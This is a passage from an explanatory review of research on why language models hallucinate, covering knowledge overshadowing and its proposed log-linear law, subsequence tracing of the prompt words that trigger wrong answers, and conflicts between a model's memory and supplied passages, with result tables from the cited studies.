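C measures how flexible the model is, μ shrinks as L grows, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A larger m or L lowers the right-hand side, which means better generalisation from the popular set. The bound agrees with the direction of the law but does not imply the law, because it has no term for the rarer set and its last term shrinks with the square root of m instead of following a logarithm.

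### A straight line and a rate with a ceiling

The law can hold only over a middle range. R cannot normally exceed 100%, but a logarithm grows without limit. A line that rises from 20% at 2:1 to 60% at 100:1, roughly the range in the plots, would reach 100% at 5,000:1 and keep rising. Web text can easily mention a famous person more than 5,000 times as often as an obscure one. The formula also gives a negative rate when P is below P_c.

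The 2024 experiments had already reached the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on random strings and measured the same relative rate, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
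| Pythia | 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

For Mistral, doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 11.7 points, but doubling it again added only 0.2. The overall level also differs greatly between the two papers. At 100:1, Llama 2 reached 100% in the 2024 paper, while the plots in the 2025 paper stop at around 60%. The constants evidently depend on how the models are trained, so those from one experiment can't be applied to another.

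An S-shaped curve would fit the same facts without breaking down at the ends. Suppose that frequency favours the popular answer by a factor of P, and the distinguishing words favour the right answer by a factor of λ. If a model weighed the two as Bayes' rule prescribes, the probability of the popular answer would be

P / (P + λ).

With λ = 20, this is 0.20 at 5:1, 0.33 at 10:1, 0.71 at 50:1 and 0.83 at 100:1. Each doubling in that range adds between 12 and 17 points, so a few noisy measurements would look much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Predictable Confabulations* makes the same point about its own recall curve, which is nearly straight in the middle. The "law" is probably the middle of such a curve. It is still useful, but it does not justify predictions for very large imbalances.

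### What random strings can stand for

Random tokens give the researchers exact control over the counts, but they also remove anything that might help a model distinguish two facts. In real text, "singer" appears with thousands of singers, and a model can learn from all of them how the word should affect its answer. When a random token appears in only one statement, the model has no other examples to learn from. Overshadowing may therefore be easier to produce in these experiments than in ordinary training.

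"Popularity" also means different things in the experiments and in the examples. In the Dubai group, m counts different questions that have the same answer. In the arithmetic task, it counts different wordings of one fact, "8 is less than 11", which competes with the rarer fact that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. In the North Korean example, the popular statements include "North Korea praises Kim Jong Un", which does not answer a question asking for a famous person or thing. The same ratio may not have the same effect in all three cases.

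The location task does not meet even the requirement that the statements share most of their words. The shared question has five words and the sentence about Majorette has ten, so L, counted in words, is about 1.5 rather than 5. Some of the sentences also suggest another answer. For example, one says that a man moved to Paris, but the answer is still "Dubai". A model that answers "Dubai" to everything may only have learned that this is the usual answer to the question. That is an error, but it is closer to calling Irina Belkov Russian because of her surname than to one fact suppressing another.

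Each group contains only one rare statement, so P rises only when m does. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of popular statements, and it does not test what happens when both sets grow. Real data suggest that the number of rarer statements matters too. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on 1,094 closed-book questions for which reliable sources give different answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The researchers counted the documents supporting each answer in a web corpus. When the counts were unbalanced, models tended to give the more common answer, as the law would suggest, but they were more likely to recall both answers when the less common one appeared in more documents. An imbalance of 1,000 documents to 100 may therefore be less harmful than one of 10 to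 1, even though the ratio is the same.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity precisely in large, noisy collections of text, and they offer only individual cases for the leading models of the time. When they asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When they described the experiment at greater length but kept the word "dead", it answered 50%. This fits the law's claim about length, but the added details also make the prompt resemble the famous puzzle more closely, so length may not be the reason.

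### An error that can disappear with more training

The most serious challenge to the law comes from an experiment that repeated much of the original experiment's design. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on random strings, with L fixed at 5 and P at 5, 25 or 100. They measured the same relative rate, but after every pass through the training data instead of only at the end. In many runs, the rate rose to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero.

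The training loss may explain why this happens. *PretrainRL* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce factual errors, describes the loss as a weighted sum in which frequent facts have far more weight than rare ones. If there are 100 popular statements for every rare one, the popular statements account for about 99% of the loss at the start, before the model has learned either kind, so most early updates to the model improve the popular answers. Suppose the model later gives each popular answer a probability of 0.99 but the rare answer only 0.01. Each popular statement then adds about 0.01 to the loss, for a total of about 1, while the rare statement adds 4.6. The rare statement now accounts for 82% of the loss, and further training mostly corrects the rare answer. Huang, Yan and colleagues observed this shift. The overshadowing rate began to fall as the rare statements' share of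 the loss approached its peak.

Overshadowing started and ended sooner with a higher popularity ratio (P) and with larger models. A higher P therefore goes with more overshadowing early in training, consistent with the law, but can go with less later. Part of the faster recovery at high P is a side effect of the experimental design, which gave the model fewer rare facts to memorise. The total amount of text was constant, and each statement has six tokens, so 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1.

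Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models until they converged but still found rates of 20% to 60%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless training stopped at different stages, which is likely but unconfirmed. The disagreement matters less for ordinary language models, because the small models recovered after many passes through a few million tokens, whereas a commercial model may see an obscure fact only a few times in trillions of tokens. Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in commercial models because training never gets far enough with the rare facts. If so, a model could overcome it with enough further training, even if the ratio stayed the same.

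### Whether larger models overshadow more

The claim about size is the most surprising part of the law and the least secure. Zhang and colleagues reason that larger models compress information more efficiently and so more readily absorb a rare fact into a popular pattern. But in the 2024 results table, the averages for Pythia barely change between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and at 100:1 the smallest Pythia has a higher hallucination rate than the largest. Most of the apparent growth comes from comparing Pythia with other model families. In the fine-tuning runs, Zhang and colleagues also updated the weights of Pythia and Phi after every 16 examples, but those of GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral after every example. With the same learning rate and number of passes, the larger models therefore received 16 times as many updates, which could have affected the hallucination rate as much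 as their size did.

*Predictable Confabulations*, by contrast, measured a rise in recall with model size. Its explanation starts from the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up interference from the others. The typical overlap between two concepts shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. A rare fact has a weak signal, but a larger model has less interference to obscure it. The paper offers this explanation as motivation for its curve, not as a proof.

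Larger models could recall more facts overall and still overshadow more of them, if they learned popular facts faster than rare ones. The questions with two accepted answers help to check this, because Pan and colleagues ran them on the Qwen3.5 family at several sizes:

| Parameters | Both accounts | Only one account | No correct account, or an added error | Both accounts, among answers with at least one and no error |
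|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2% | 17% | 81% | 9% |
| 9B | 12% | 46% | 42% | 21% |
| 35B | 21% | 56% | 23% | 27% |
| 122B | 28% | 57% | 15% | 33% |
| 397B | 32% | 59% | 9% | 35% |

Among the questions on which a model recalled something correct and made no error, the share of answers with both accounts rose with each increase in model size. The number of one-sided answers also more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but the smallest model could not answer most of those questions at all. R is supposed to make a similar correction by dividing by the recall of popular facts, so these results count against the claim that larger models overshadow more. They are not a direct test, because the question about Mother Teresa's birth date contains no detail that points to the rarer account, and a model that leaves that account out has not ignored anything in the prompt.

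## Tracing a wrong answer to the words that triggered it

In the overshadowing experiments, the researchers knew which words competed because they had written the training data. With an ordinary prompt, someone first has to find the words that triggered the wrong answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding them and a single theory meant to cover co-occurrence, shortcuts, overshadowing and several other causes.

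One of their examples, for OLMo-7B, describes a successful singer born in New York and breaks off after "He is El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model tends to complete the name as Elton John, who is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" even more likely. The added sentence is not evidence that the singer is Elton John, but it mentions a film he wrote songs for.

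### The association score

A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens, or none, and keeping the rest in order. The remaining tokens need not have been neighbours, so "Lion", "King", "El" is a subsequence of the singer prompt. Sun and colleagues measure how strongly a subsequence s of the prompt is associated with a piece of output o by

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)],

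where P(o) is the probability that the model's output contains o, over all realistic prompts, and P(o | s) is the same probability for prompts that contain s. This is the pointwise mutual information computed earlier for "Hillary" and "Michelle", with strings of tokens in place of single words and a model's outputs in place of documents.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts and 100 of the answers contain "Elton John", so P(o) is 0.01. Of the 200 prompts that contain "Lion", "King" and "El", 40 lead to "Elton John", so P(o | s) is 0.20. The score is log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. A score of zero would mean the trigger makes no difference.

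If all the subsequences of a prompt acted independently, their scores would simply add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + the sum of Ψ(o, s) over every subsequence s of the prompt.

A model then favours a wrong answer h over the right answer g if the total for h is higher. Sun and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the two answers are about equally common overall and that one trigger dominates each sum. The condition for a hallucination becomes

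Ψ(h, s_h) > Ψ(g, s_g),

where s_h and s_g are the strongest triggers for the two answers. If "born in New York" and "El" together make "Elvis Crespo" four times as likely as usual, his score is log 4, or about 1.4. Elton John wins with 3.0 and is five times as likely.

Assuming that both answers are equally common ignores fame, which the studies of popular wrong answers suggest is important. Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs and "Elvis Crespo" in 0.1%. If a prompt triples the first rate and multiplies the second by eight, the rates become 3% and 0.8%. The more famous name is still more likely, even though the prompt points more strongly to the other one, and searching for a trigger would not explain why. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the opposite error. Its main theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between two candidates,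 so the answer depends on their frequency in training. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, probably offer a better starting point because they account for both frequency and the prompt, multiplying how common each competing association is by how well the question fits it.

### Two kinds of error

Sun and colleagues distinguish two cases by the size of the gap between the scores. If the wrong answer's score is much higher, the model is overconfident and will usually make the same mistake again. They put parametric knowledge bias, spurious correlations, shortcuts and overshadowing in this category, arguing that in all four the model relies too heavily on an incorrect or incomplete set of triggers.

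If the scores are nearly equal, random token sampling decides the answer. Often both scores are close to zero because the fact is rare, the prompt is unlike anything in the training text, or the model wasn't trained enough. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are consistent with such a near-tie. So are the results in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), where repeated runs of the same prompt started from identical internal states and diverged at the first generated token.

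Sun and colleagues say their framework covers 15 known causes of hallucination, including false premises in a prompt, which add to the wrong answer's score. They offer this part as intuition, not proof. The framework works best for Irina Belkov, whose surname is plainly a trigger for "Russian", and less well for the Varenian finance minister. The words "finance minister" and "Varenia" trigger "Brandt", but the model may have no stored association for the right answer, "Olin". It has to copy the name from the article, which it can do even with a name it has never seen. Learned associations between particular strings do not explain that ability.

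### Searching for the trigger

A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsequences, so nobody can test them all. Sun and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with near neighbours. These are tokens with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. "Born", for example, can become "died" or "married".
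2. They run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the original wrong answer.
3. They score each single token by how often the wrong answer appears when that token is still in place, and keep the 20 best.
4. They extend each of these by one more token from the prompt, score the results and again keep the best 20. They repeat this step until the trigger reaches a set length or stops improving.

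Beam search keeps several candidates at each step, which makes the program less likely to miss a trigger whose individual tokens look unimportant.

In one test, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on arXiv, a server for research papers, and asked it to summarise the paper without web search. The model instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a popular way of training neural networks. The trigger consisted of pieces of the link, including "https", "xiv", "/pdf" and the digits "1410", which stand for October 2014. Sun and colleagues then put similar links into two unrelated prompts, one of gibberish in several scripts and one about a cat jumping over the moon, and GPT-4o named the Adam paper both times. They note that other famous papers of the period can also come up.

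This example shows a weakness in the division into two cases. GPT-4o could not open the link and may never have learned which paper it belonged to. The gap between the scores could be large because the right association was missing, rather than because the wrong one was unusually strong. In the Belkov example, the training text contained the right nationality. The framework puts both errors in the same class, but only GPT-4o's would require supplying a missing fact.

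### Tests on HALoGEN

HALoGEN is a benchmark of 10,923 prompts, many with programs that check the answers. Sun and colleagues used seven of its tasks to compare their method with older ones that give each token of a prompt an importance score. Each method selected half of the prompt's tokens. The researchers then replaced the rest in four ways: with BERT's guesses, with random tokens, with words chosen by GPT-4o-mini, and by having ChatGPT write a new sentence around the selected tokens. The reproducibility score is the percentage of these new prompts that produced the original wrong answer again.

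Subsequence tracing averaged 46.5 on Llama-70B, compared with 19.8 for the best older method, and 42.5 on OLMo-7B, compared with 27.5. The table compares it with whichever older method did best on each task.

| Task | Llama-70B: tracing | Llama-70B: best older method | OLMo-7B: tracing | OLMo-7B: best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing code packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Biographies | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
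| Questions with false premises | 18.7 | 6.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
| Prime numbers | 70.4 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| US senators | 42.9 | 11.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| Counting and listing | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| Scientific references | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |

The choice of test explains part of this lead. The older methods are designed to explain one output in one prompt, whereas the new method searches for tokens that reproduce the answer across many prompts, which is also what the score measures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and they did fill the gaps differently in the search and in the test.

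A bigger limitation is that, for each task, Sun and colleagues used only the 100 prompts with the most frequently repeated wrong answers. These errors are the most likely to have a strong trigger, so the results do not show what share of all hallucinations have one.

The score also counts any appearance of the chosen word, even when the model doesn't repeat the original mistake. When asked how many planets contain the letter "l", Llama said that three contain a "C" and listed Mercury, Mars and Neptune. The researchers chose "Neptune" as the wrong answer to reproduce. One of their new prompts mentioned planets and letter names, and the model gave the number as eight and listed seven planets, including Neptune. They present this as a reproduction, although Neptune belongs on any list of planets. Almost any prompt about planets might produce the word, which helps to explain why even the older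 methods scored around 60 on counting and listing. Dividing by P(o), as the association score does, would correct for this, but the reproducibility score omits this step.

### From the training text to the trigger

Sun and colleagues checked whether the triggers came from OLMo's public training text by measuring what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the wrong answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with reproducibility, so it accounts for about half of the variation. This is a useful link between data and errors, but it has the same weakness as Kang and Choi's counts. For example, "planets" and "Neptune" share many documents simply because Neptune is a planet.

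Tong and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one, then further trained three existing models on text about them. The text linked one of the shared facts to one person more often than to the other. As this imbalance grew from zero to its maximum, the models' preference for the person more often linked to the fact, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3. Frequency therefore causes such preferences, but the effect was about nine times as large in Ministral as in Llama.

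Sun and colleagues explain the influence of frequency through the gradient, the quantity that tells the training software how to change the weights. For a subsequence s and a next token y, they show that its contribution is at most

C · P(s) · |p̂(y | s) − P(y | s)|.

P(s) is the share of training sequences that contain s, and P(y | s) is how often y comes next in those sequences. p̂(y | s) is the average probability the model gives to y there, and C depends on the size of the weights. Suppose a common pattern occurs in one sequence in a thousand and the model's probability is off by 0.1. Leaving out C, the product of the pattern's frequency and the error is 0.0001. For a pattern that occurs in one sequence in a million, an error of 0.9 gives a product of only 0.0000009, about 110 times smaller.

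The formula gives an upper limit, so it shows that a rare pattern cannot have much effect on the weights, but not that a common pattern must have a large one. It also allows for the late recovery that Huang, Yan and colleagues saw in their overshadowing experiments, because the rare pattern has a higher limit than the common one once the error on the common pattern falls below 0.0009.

The common pattern can be true. If "Elton John" usually follows "singer" and "El" in the training text, a model that predicts that name after those words has learned the text correctly. To get the New York singer right, it must also learn the longer, rarer pattern that includes his birthplace. Sun and colleagues point out that OLMo-7B cannot store every such pattern, because it has 7 billion parameters and its training text has about 3 trillion tokens.

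Sun and colleagues simplify the network considerably in their derivation. They replace attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, with a linear version, and they assume that all training sequences have the same length and the same last token. They also assume that training can adjust each association score separately, but in a real model the scores share weights, so changing one affects others. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) gives some independent support. It expresses the leading terms of the gradient using statistics of the training text, such as which tokens follow one another and which appear in similar contexts, with frequent tokens counting for more. In that analysis, a model also learns that some tokens are interchangeable, which counts of exact subsequences miss.

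### Triggers that overlap

Scores add up only if the subsequences of a prompt are independent of one another, both in general and among prompts that lead to the same output. Overlapping subsequences are not independent, because every prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion". Suppose that "Lion" and "King" only ever appear together in the prompts, and that "Elton John" appears in 20% of the outputs for those prompts instead of the usual 1%. "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" then each have a score of log 20. Adding all three scores counts the same evidence three times and gives an impossible probability of 0.01 × 20³ = 80.

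Sun and colleagues argue that a transformer can give different subsequences nearly perpendicular embeddings, so that their associations act independently. They prove this by constructing suitable weights by hand, which shows that such a network is possible but not that training produces one. Even if it did, separate embeddings would not stop "Lion" and "Lion King" from occurring together. The search scores each candidate trigger as a whole instead of using the sum, so the false assumption weakens the theory more than the method.

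There is good evidence that words affect a model's output in combination. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid many combinations of words, sentences or image patches from several models and tried to predict how the output would change. Predictions that allowed for combined effects were about 15 to 25% more accurate than those that added up separate effects. When a group of words mattered, the same group with one word removed usually mattered too. This pattern is encouraging for beam search, which builds a trigger one token at a time, but the researchers tested it only on movie reviews and image captions.

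### Removing the trigger

Sun and colleagues keep the trigger and change the rest of the prompt. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the trigger is enough to produce it. This test does not show that the trigger was necessary, because other words in the original prompt might have produced the same answer without it.

Tong and colleagues give a model a prompt describing a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but had no connection with an act called the All-Stars, and the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Both recorded for Warner Bros., but only Stewart had no connection with the All-Stars. The model chooses Clapton, and Tong and colleagues suspect this is because "Warner Bros. Records" is more closely tied to him in the training text. In a larger test with questions about pairs of similar scientists, they neutralised one keyword at a time by replacing its embedding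 with an average one.

This shifted the balance between the two candidates by an average of 0.45 (in log-probability per token) when the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 when it had answered correctly, so a strong trigger is not a sign of an error. Conflict between keywords was a slightly better sign. The two words favoured different candidates in 19.3% of keyword pairs when the answer was wrong, against 13.7% when it was right. This fits the inequality of Sun and colleagues, in which errors depend on the balance between associations and not on the strength of one. It fits less well with their claim that a single trigger usually dominates, because even in correct answers, combinations of three or more keywords accounted for 28.5% of the effects that simple addition could not explain.

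*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) compared subsequence tracing with other methods on questions such as whether a trunk seen in a forest is a car part. Language models judged how well each method's explanation accounted for the answer. On average, subsequence tracing scored 0.56, methods that score single tokens scored 0.23 to 0.37, a method that intervenes inside the network scored 0.59, and the paper's own method scored 0.71. The four models tested had at most about a billion parameters. The judges saw only the prompt, the answers and the explanation, so they may have rewarded explanations that merely sounded right. The ranking still supports Sun and colleagues' main claim about single-token scores, on a measure that Sun's group did not design.

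According to *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant context can mislead a model through abstract classes, so the trigger may not be a particular word. For example, an unrelated remark about Lisbon might push the answer to a question about someone's native language towards "Portuguese". The search could easily miss this if it replaces "Lisbon" with a near neighbour such as "Porto", because the wrong answer would remain just as likely and "Lisbon" would appear to have had no effect.

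Tracing has since been extended to agents, whose errors may originate many steps earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a wrong passage back through the turns of a conversation, including the results of any tools the agent used. Its F1 score, which rewards finding the true sources without adding false ones, was 40 to 50 points higher than that of methods that do not trace recursively. But when it started from the wrong passage, it rarely found the evidence for the right answer, because that evidence had not produced the passage. Any search for s_h has the same limitation. To find s_g and compare the two scores, someone must also trace the right answer, which requires already knowing it.

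## Answering from memory against the supplied text

To set a model's memory against the supplied text, researchers can check which answer the model recalls and then put a different one in the prompt. This creates a knowledge conflict, and the model's answer shows which source it followed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from contradictions between documents and from inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge, where rewording a question changes the answer.

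### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, create conflicts by entity substitution:

1. They give a model a question and a passage that answers it. For example, they ask whom the US fought in World War I and supply a text saying that it declared war on Germany in 1917. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly.
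2. They replace every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, such as "Taiwan".
3. They ask again and count how often the model gives the old answer, the new answer or something else.

The memorisation ratio is

M = p_old / (p_old + p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the shares of old and new answers. Suppose a model passes the first step on 200 questions. After the swap, it gives the old answer 60 times, the new answer 90 times and some other answer 50 times. The ratio is 60/(60 + 90) = 0.40, although only 30% of all its answers were old ones. A model that gave 6 old answers, 9 new ones and 185 others would also have a ratio of 0.40.

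The other answers matter because the model had answered all these questions correctly before the swap. In one case, the altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird" rather than "Chile" or the correct "the crazy chicken". Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy words from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, but it still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

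The main model was T5, an older model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The ratio was 29.5% on the questions used for fine-tuning but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Most of the memory that overrode the passages therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning, not pre-training. On the fine-tuning questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

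The ratio also depended on the passages used in fine-tuning, so parametric knowledge bias is not a fixed property of a model. The less often those passages contained the answer, the more the model later relied on memory, which is reasonable when passages are unreliable. Adding swapped passages to the fine-tuning data reduced the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model trained with several passages per question had a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions.

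*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never knew the old answer. A high ratio isn't always a fault. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, T5 gave the old answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. But the altered passages made little sense, and a careful human reader might have ignored them too.

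### A remembered conclusion and an irrelevant premise

A model can also answer from memory when the supplied text is irrelevant to the question rather than in conflict with the model's memory. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by asking models whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the conclusion. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not imply the conclusion. After this change, the right answer was almost always "no".

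McKenna and colleagues also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to say that a random premise implied a conclusion if it had called that conclusion true. The figure was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B. They call this attestation bias, because a conclusion the model calls true is probably attested somewhere in its training text. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to imply the conclusion. Those cases could explain a doubling only if they were heavily concentrated among the conclusions the models had called true.

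Such answers are faithfulness errors, even if they are factually correct. If a company's rulebook does not mention a right that employees usually have, a model with this bias might say that the rulebook grants it.

In a second test, McKenna and colleagues kept the valid inferences but replaced the names in both sentences, either with placeholders or with real places and foods chosen at random. With placeholders, "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". The logic stayed the same, so the answers should not have changed. The table shows recall, the percentage of valid inferences that each model accepted.

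| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random, rare in news text | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random, common in news text | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

Precision, the share of accepted inferences that were valid, changed by at most seven points. The models had evidently been using the names to recall whether a conclusion was true. Some of the losses in that row might be due to placeholders looking unnatural, but that cannot explain why the models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about a name a model has been trained on, the less able it is to draw new inferences about that name. In one of their altered sentences, Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples. A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki has more evidence that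 this is unlikely, even though the task is only to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

The same study found that the models also relied on a spurious correlation, which McKenna and colleagues call relative frequency bias. Specific expressions tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one. For example, anyone who sprints also runs. An inference from a rare verb phrase to a common one is therefore more likely to be valid, but the difference in frequency does not make it valid. McKenna and colleagues estimated how common each phrase was from Google's counts of words in books, and left out the third of pairs with roughly equal frequencies. They again used random premises, but replaced names with placeholders so that the models could hardly use memory. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were respectively 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept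 an invalid inference when the premise had the rarer phrase.

Splitting the original test into cases where a bias points to the right answer and cases where it points to the wrong one shows how much the two biases matter. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when attestation bias favoured the right answer and 10.8 when it favoured the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. The gap for relative frequency was only about 10 points with the original names, and 13 to 20 with placeholders. On another dataset, attestation bias lowered PaLM's score by less than 4 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, which suggests that both biases begin in pre-training. Instructions to ignore memorised information made little difference.

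### What retrieval changed

In ordinary use, supplied text often comes from retrieval, in which a search program finds passages and adds them to the prompt. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models questions with and without such passages, then asked them whether their answers were right. Without passages, GPT-4 answered 34.6% of a sample from Natural Questions correctly but judged 90.2% of its answers correct. With passages chosen for similarity of meaning, its accuracy rose to 43.6% and the share of answers it judged correct fell to 66.4%.

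The gap is partly due to scoring, which required an exact match with the reference, so a correct answer with an extra word counted as wrong. Still, GPT-4 judged its own answers correctly only 39% of the time without retrieved passages and 51% with them. Retrieval also moved Llama 2 from overconfident to extremely underconfident. Its accuracy doubled from 16.6% to 33.4%, but the share of answers it judged correct fell from 58.4% to 5.2%.

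The passages came from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. Ren and colleagues infer that the models could not make full use of what they had learned. Retrieval could also reduce accuracy. GPT-4 answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA well from memory, but adding the passages lowered its accuracy from 75.8% to 69.0%. Ren and colleagues examined cases in which a right answer had become wrong and found that the models had often picked up incorrect material from the passages.

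### Passages that make sense

Replacing a name in a passage often makes the passage contradict itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They suspected that models ignored such passages because the passages were incoherent, not because models always favor what they memorized.

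To test this, the researchers first had each of eight models answer a question from memory and explain its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting an alternative answer. The researchers kept a question only if the explanation and the passage clearly supported their respective answers and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own explanation. Finally, the model chose between its original answer, the alternative answer and "uncertain".

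When both supplied passages contradicted memory, the memorisation ratio on questions about people, films and places was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, although the same models had mostly kept to memory when the passages contained swapped names. The coherence of a passage therefore affects the result at least as much as the choice of model. It may also help explain the effect of size that Longpre and colleagues found, since larger models may have kept to the old answer partly because they were better at detecting that something was wrong with the passage.

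With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, meaning a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory. The label is doubtful for ChatGPT, because choosing between the passages at random would give 50%. GPT-4 did show a preference. Its ratio with one passage on each side reached about 80% on the most popular topics, and it kept its remembered answer 50.3% of the time even when two passages contradicted that answer and only one supported it.

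The order of the passages could matter more than memory or evidence. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first, and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

Xie and colleagues deliberately included questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. One model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it named the real producer, Otto Preminger. The memorisation ratio does not distinguish this case, in which the model should accept the passage's answer, from one in which it should keep its remembered answer, such as when a passage names the Mauritanian town of Néma as the capital of France.

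### Two failures that need two rates

Suppose we test two models on 200 knowledge conflicts. In 100 of them, the passage is right and the models' memory is out of date. In the other 100, their memory is right and the passage is false. Model A answers from memory in 50 cases of each kind. Model B answers from memory in 5 cases where the passage is right and 95 where it is false. If both models follow the passage in the remaining cases, they have the same memorisation ratio of 0.50, but model A gives 100 wrong answers and model B gives 10.

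Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore measure two conditional probabilities:

prior bias = P(answer with the passage is wrong | passage right, closed-book answer wrong)

context bias = P(answer with the passage is wrong | passage wrong, closed-book answer right)

A model that always copies the passage has a prior bias of 0 and a context bias of 1, while one that ignores every passage has the reverse. Only a model that can tell good passages from bad ones scores low on both.

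ClashEval has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. The researchers altered the answer in each passage by varying amounts, from a slightly different number to an absurd name. The table shows how often each model followed the wrong source when only its memory or only the passage was right. The other answers were either right or matched neither source.

| Model | Followed a false passage although its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer although the passage was right |
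|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

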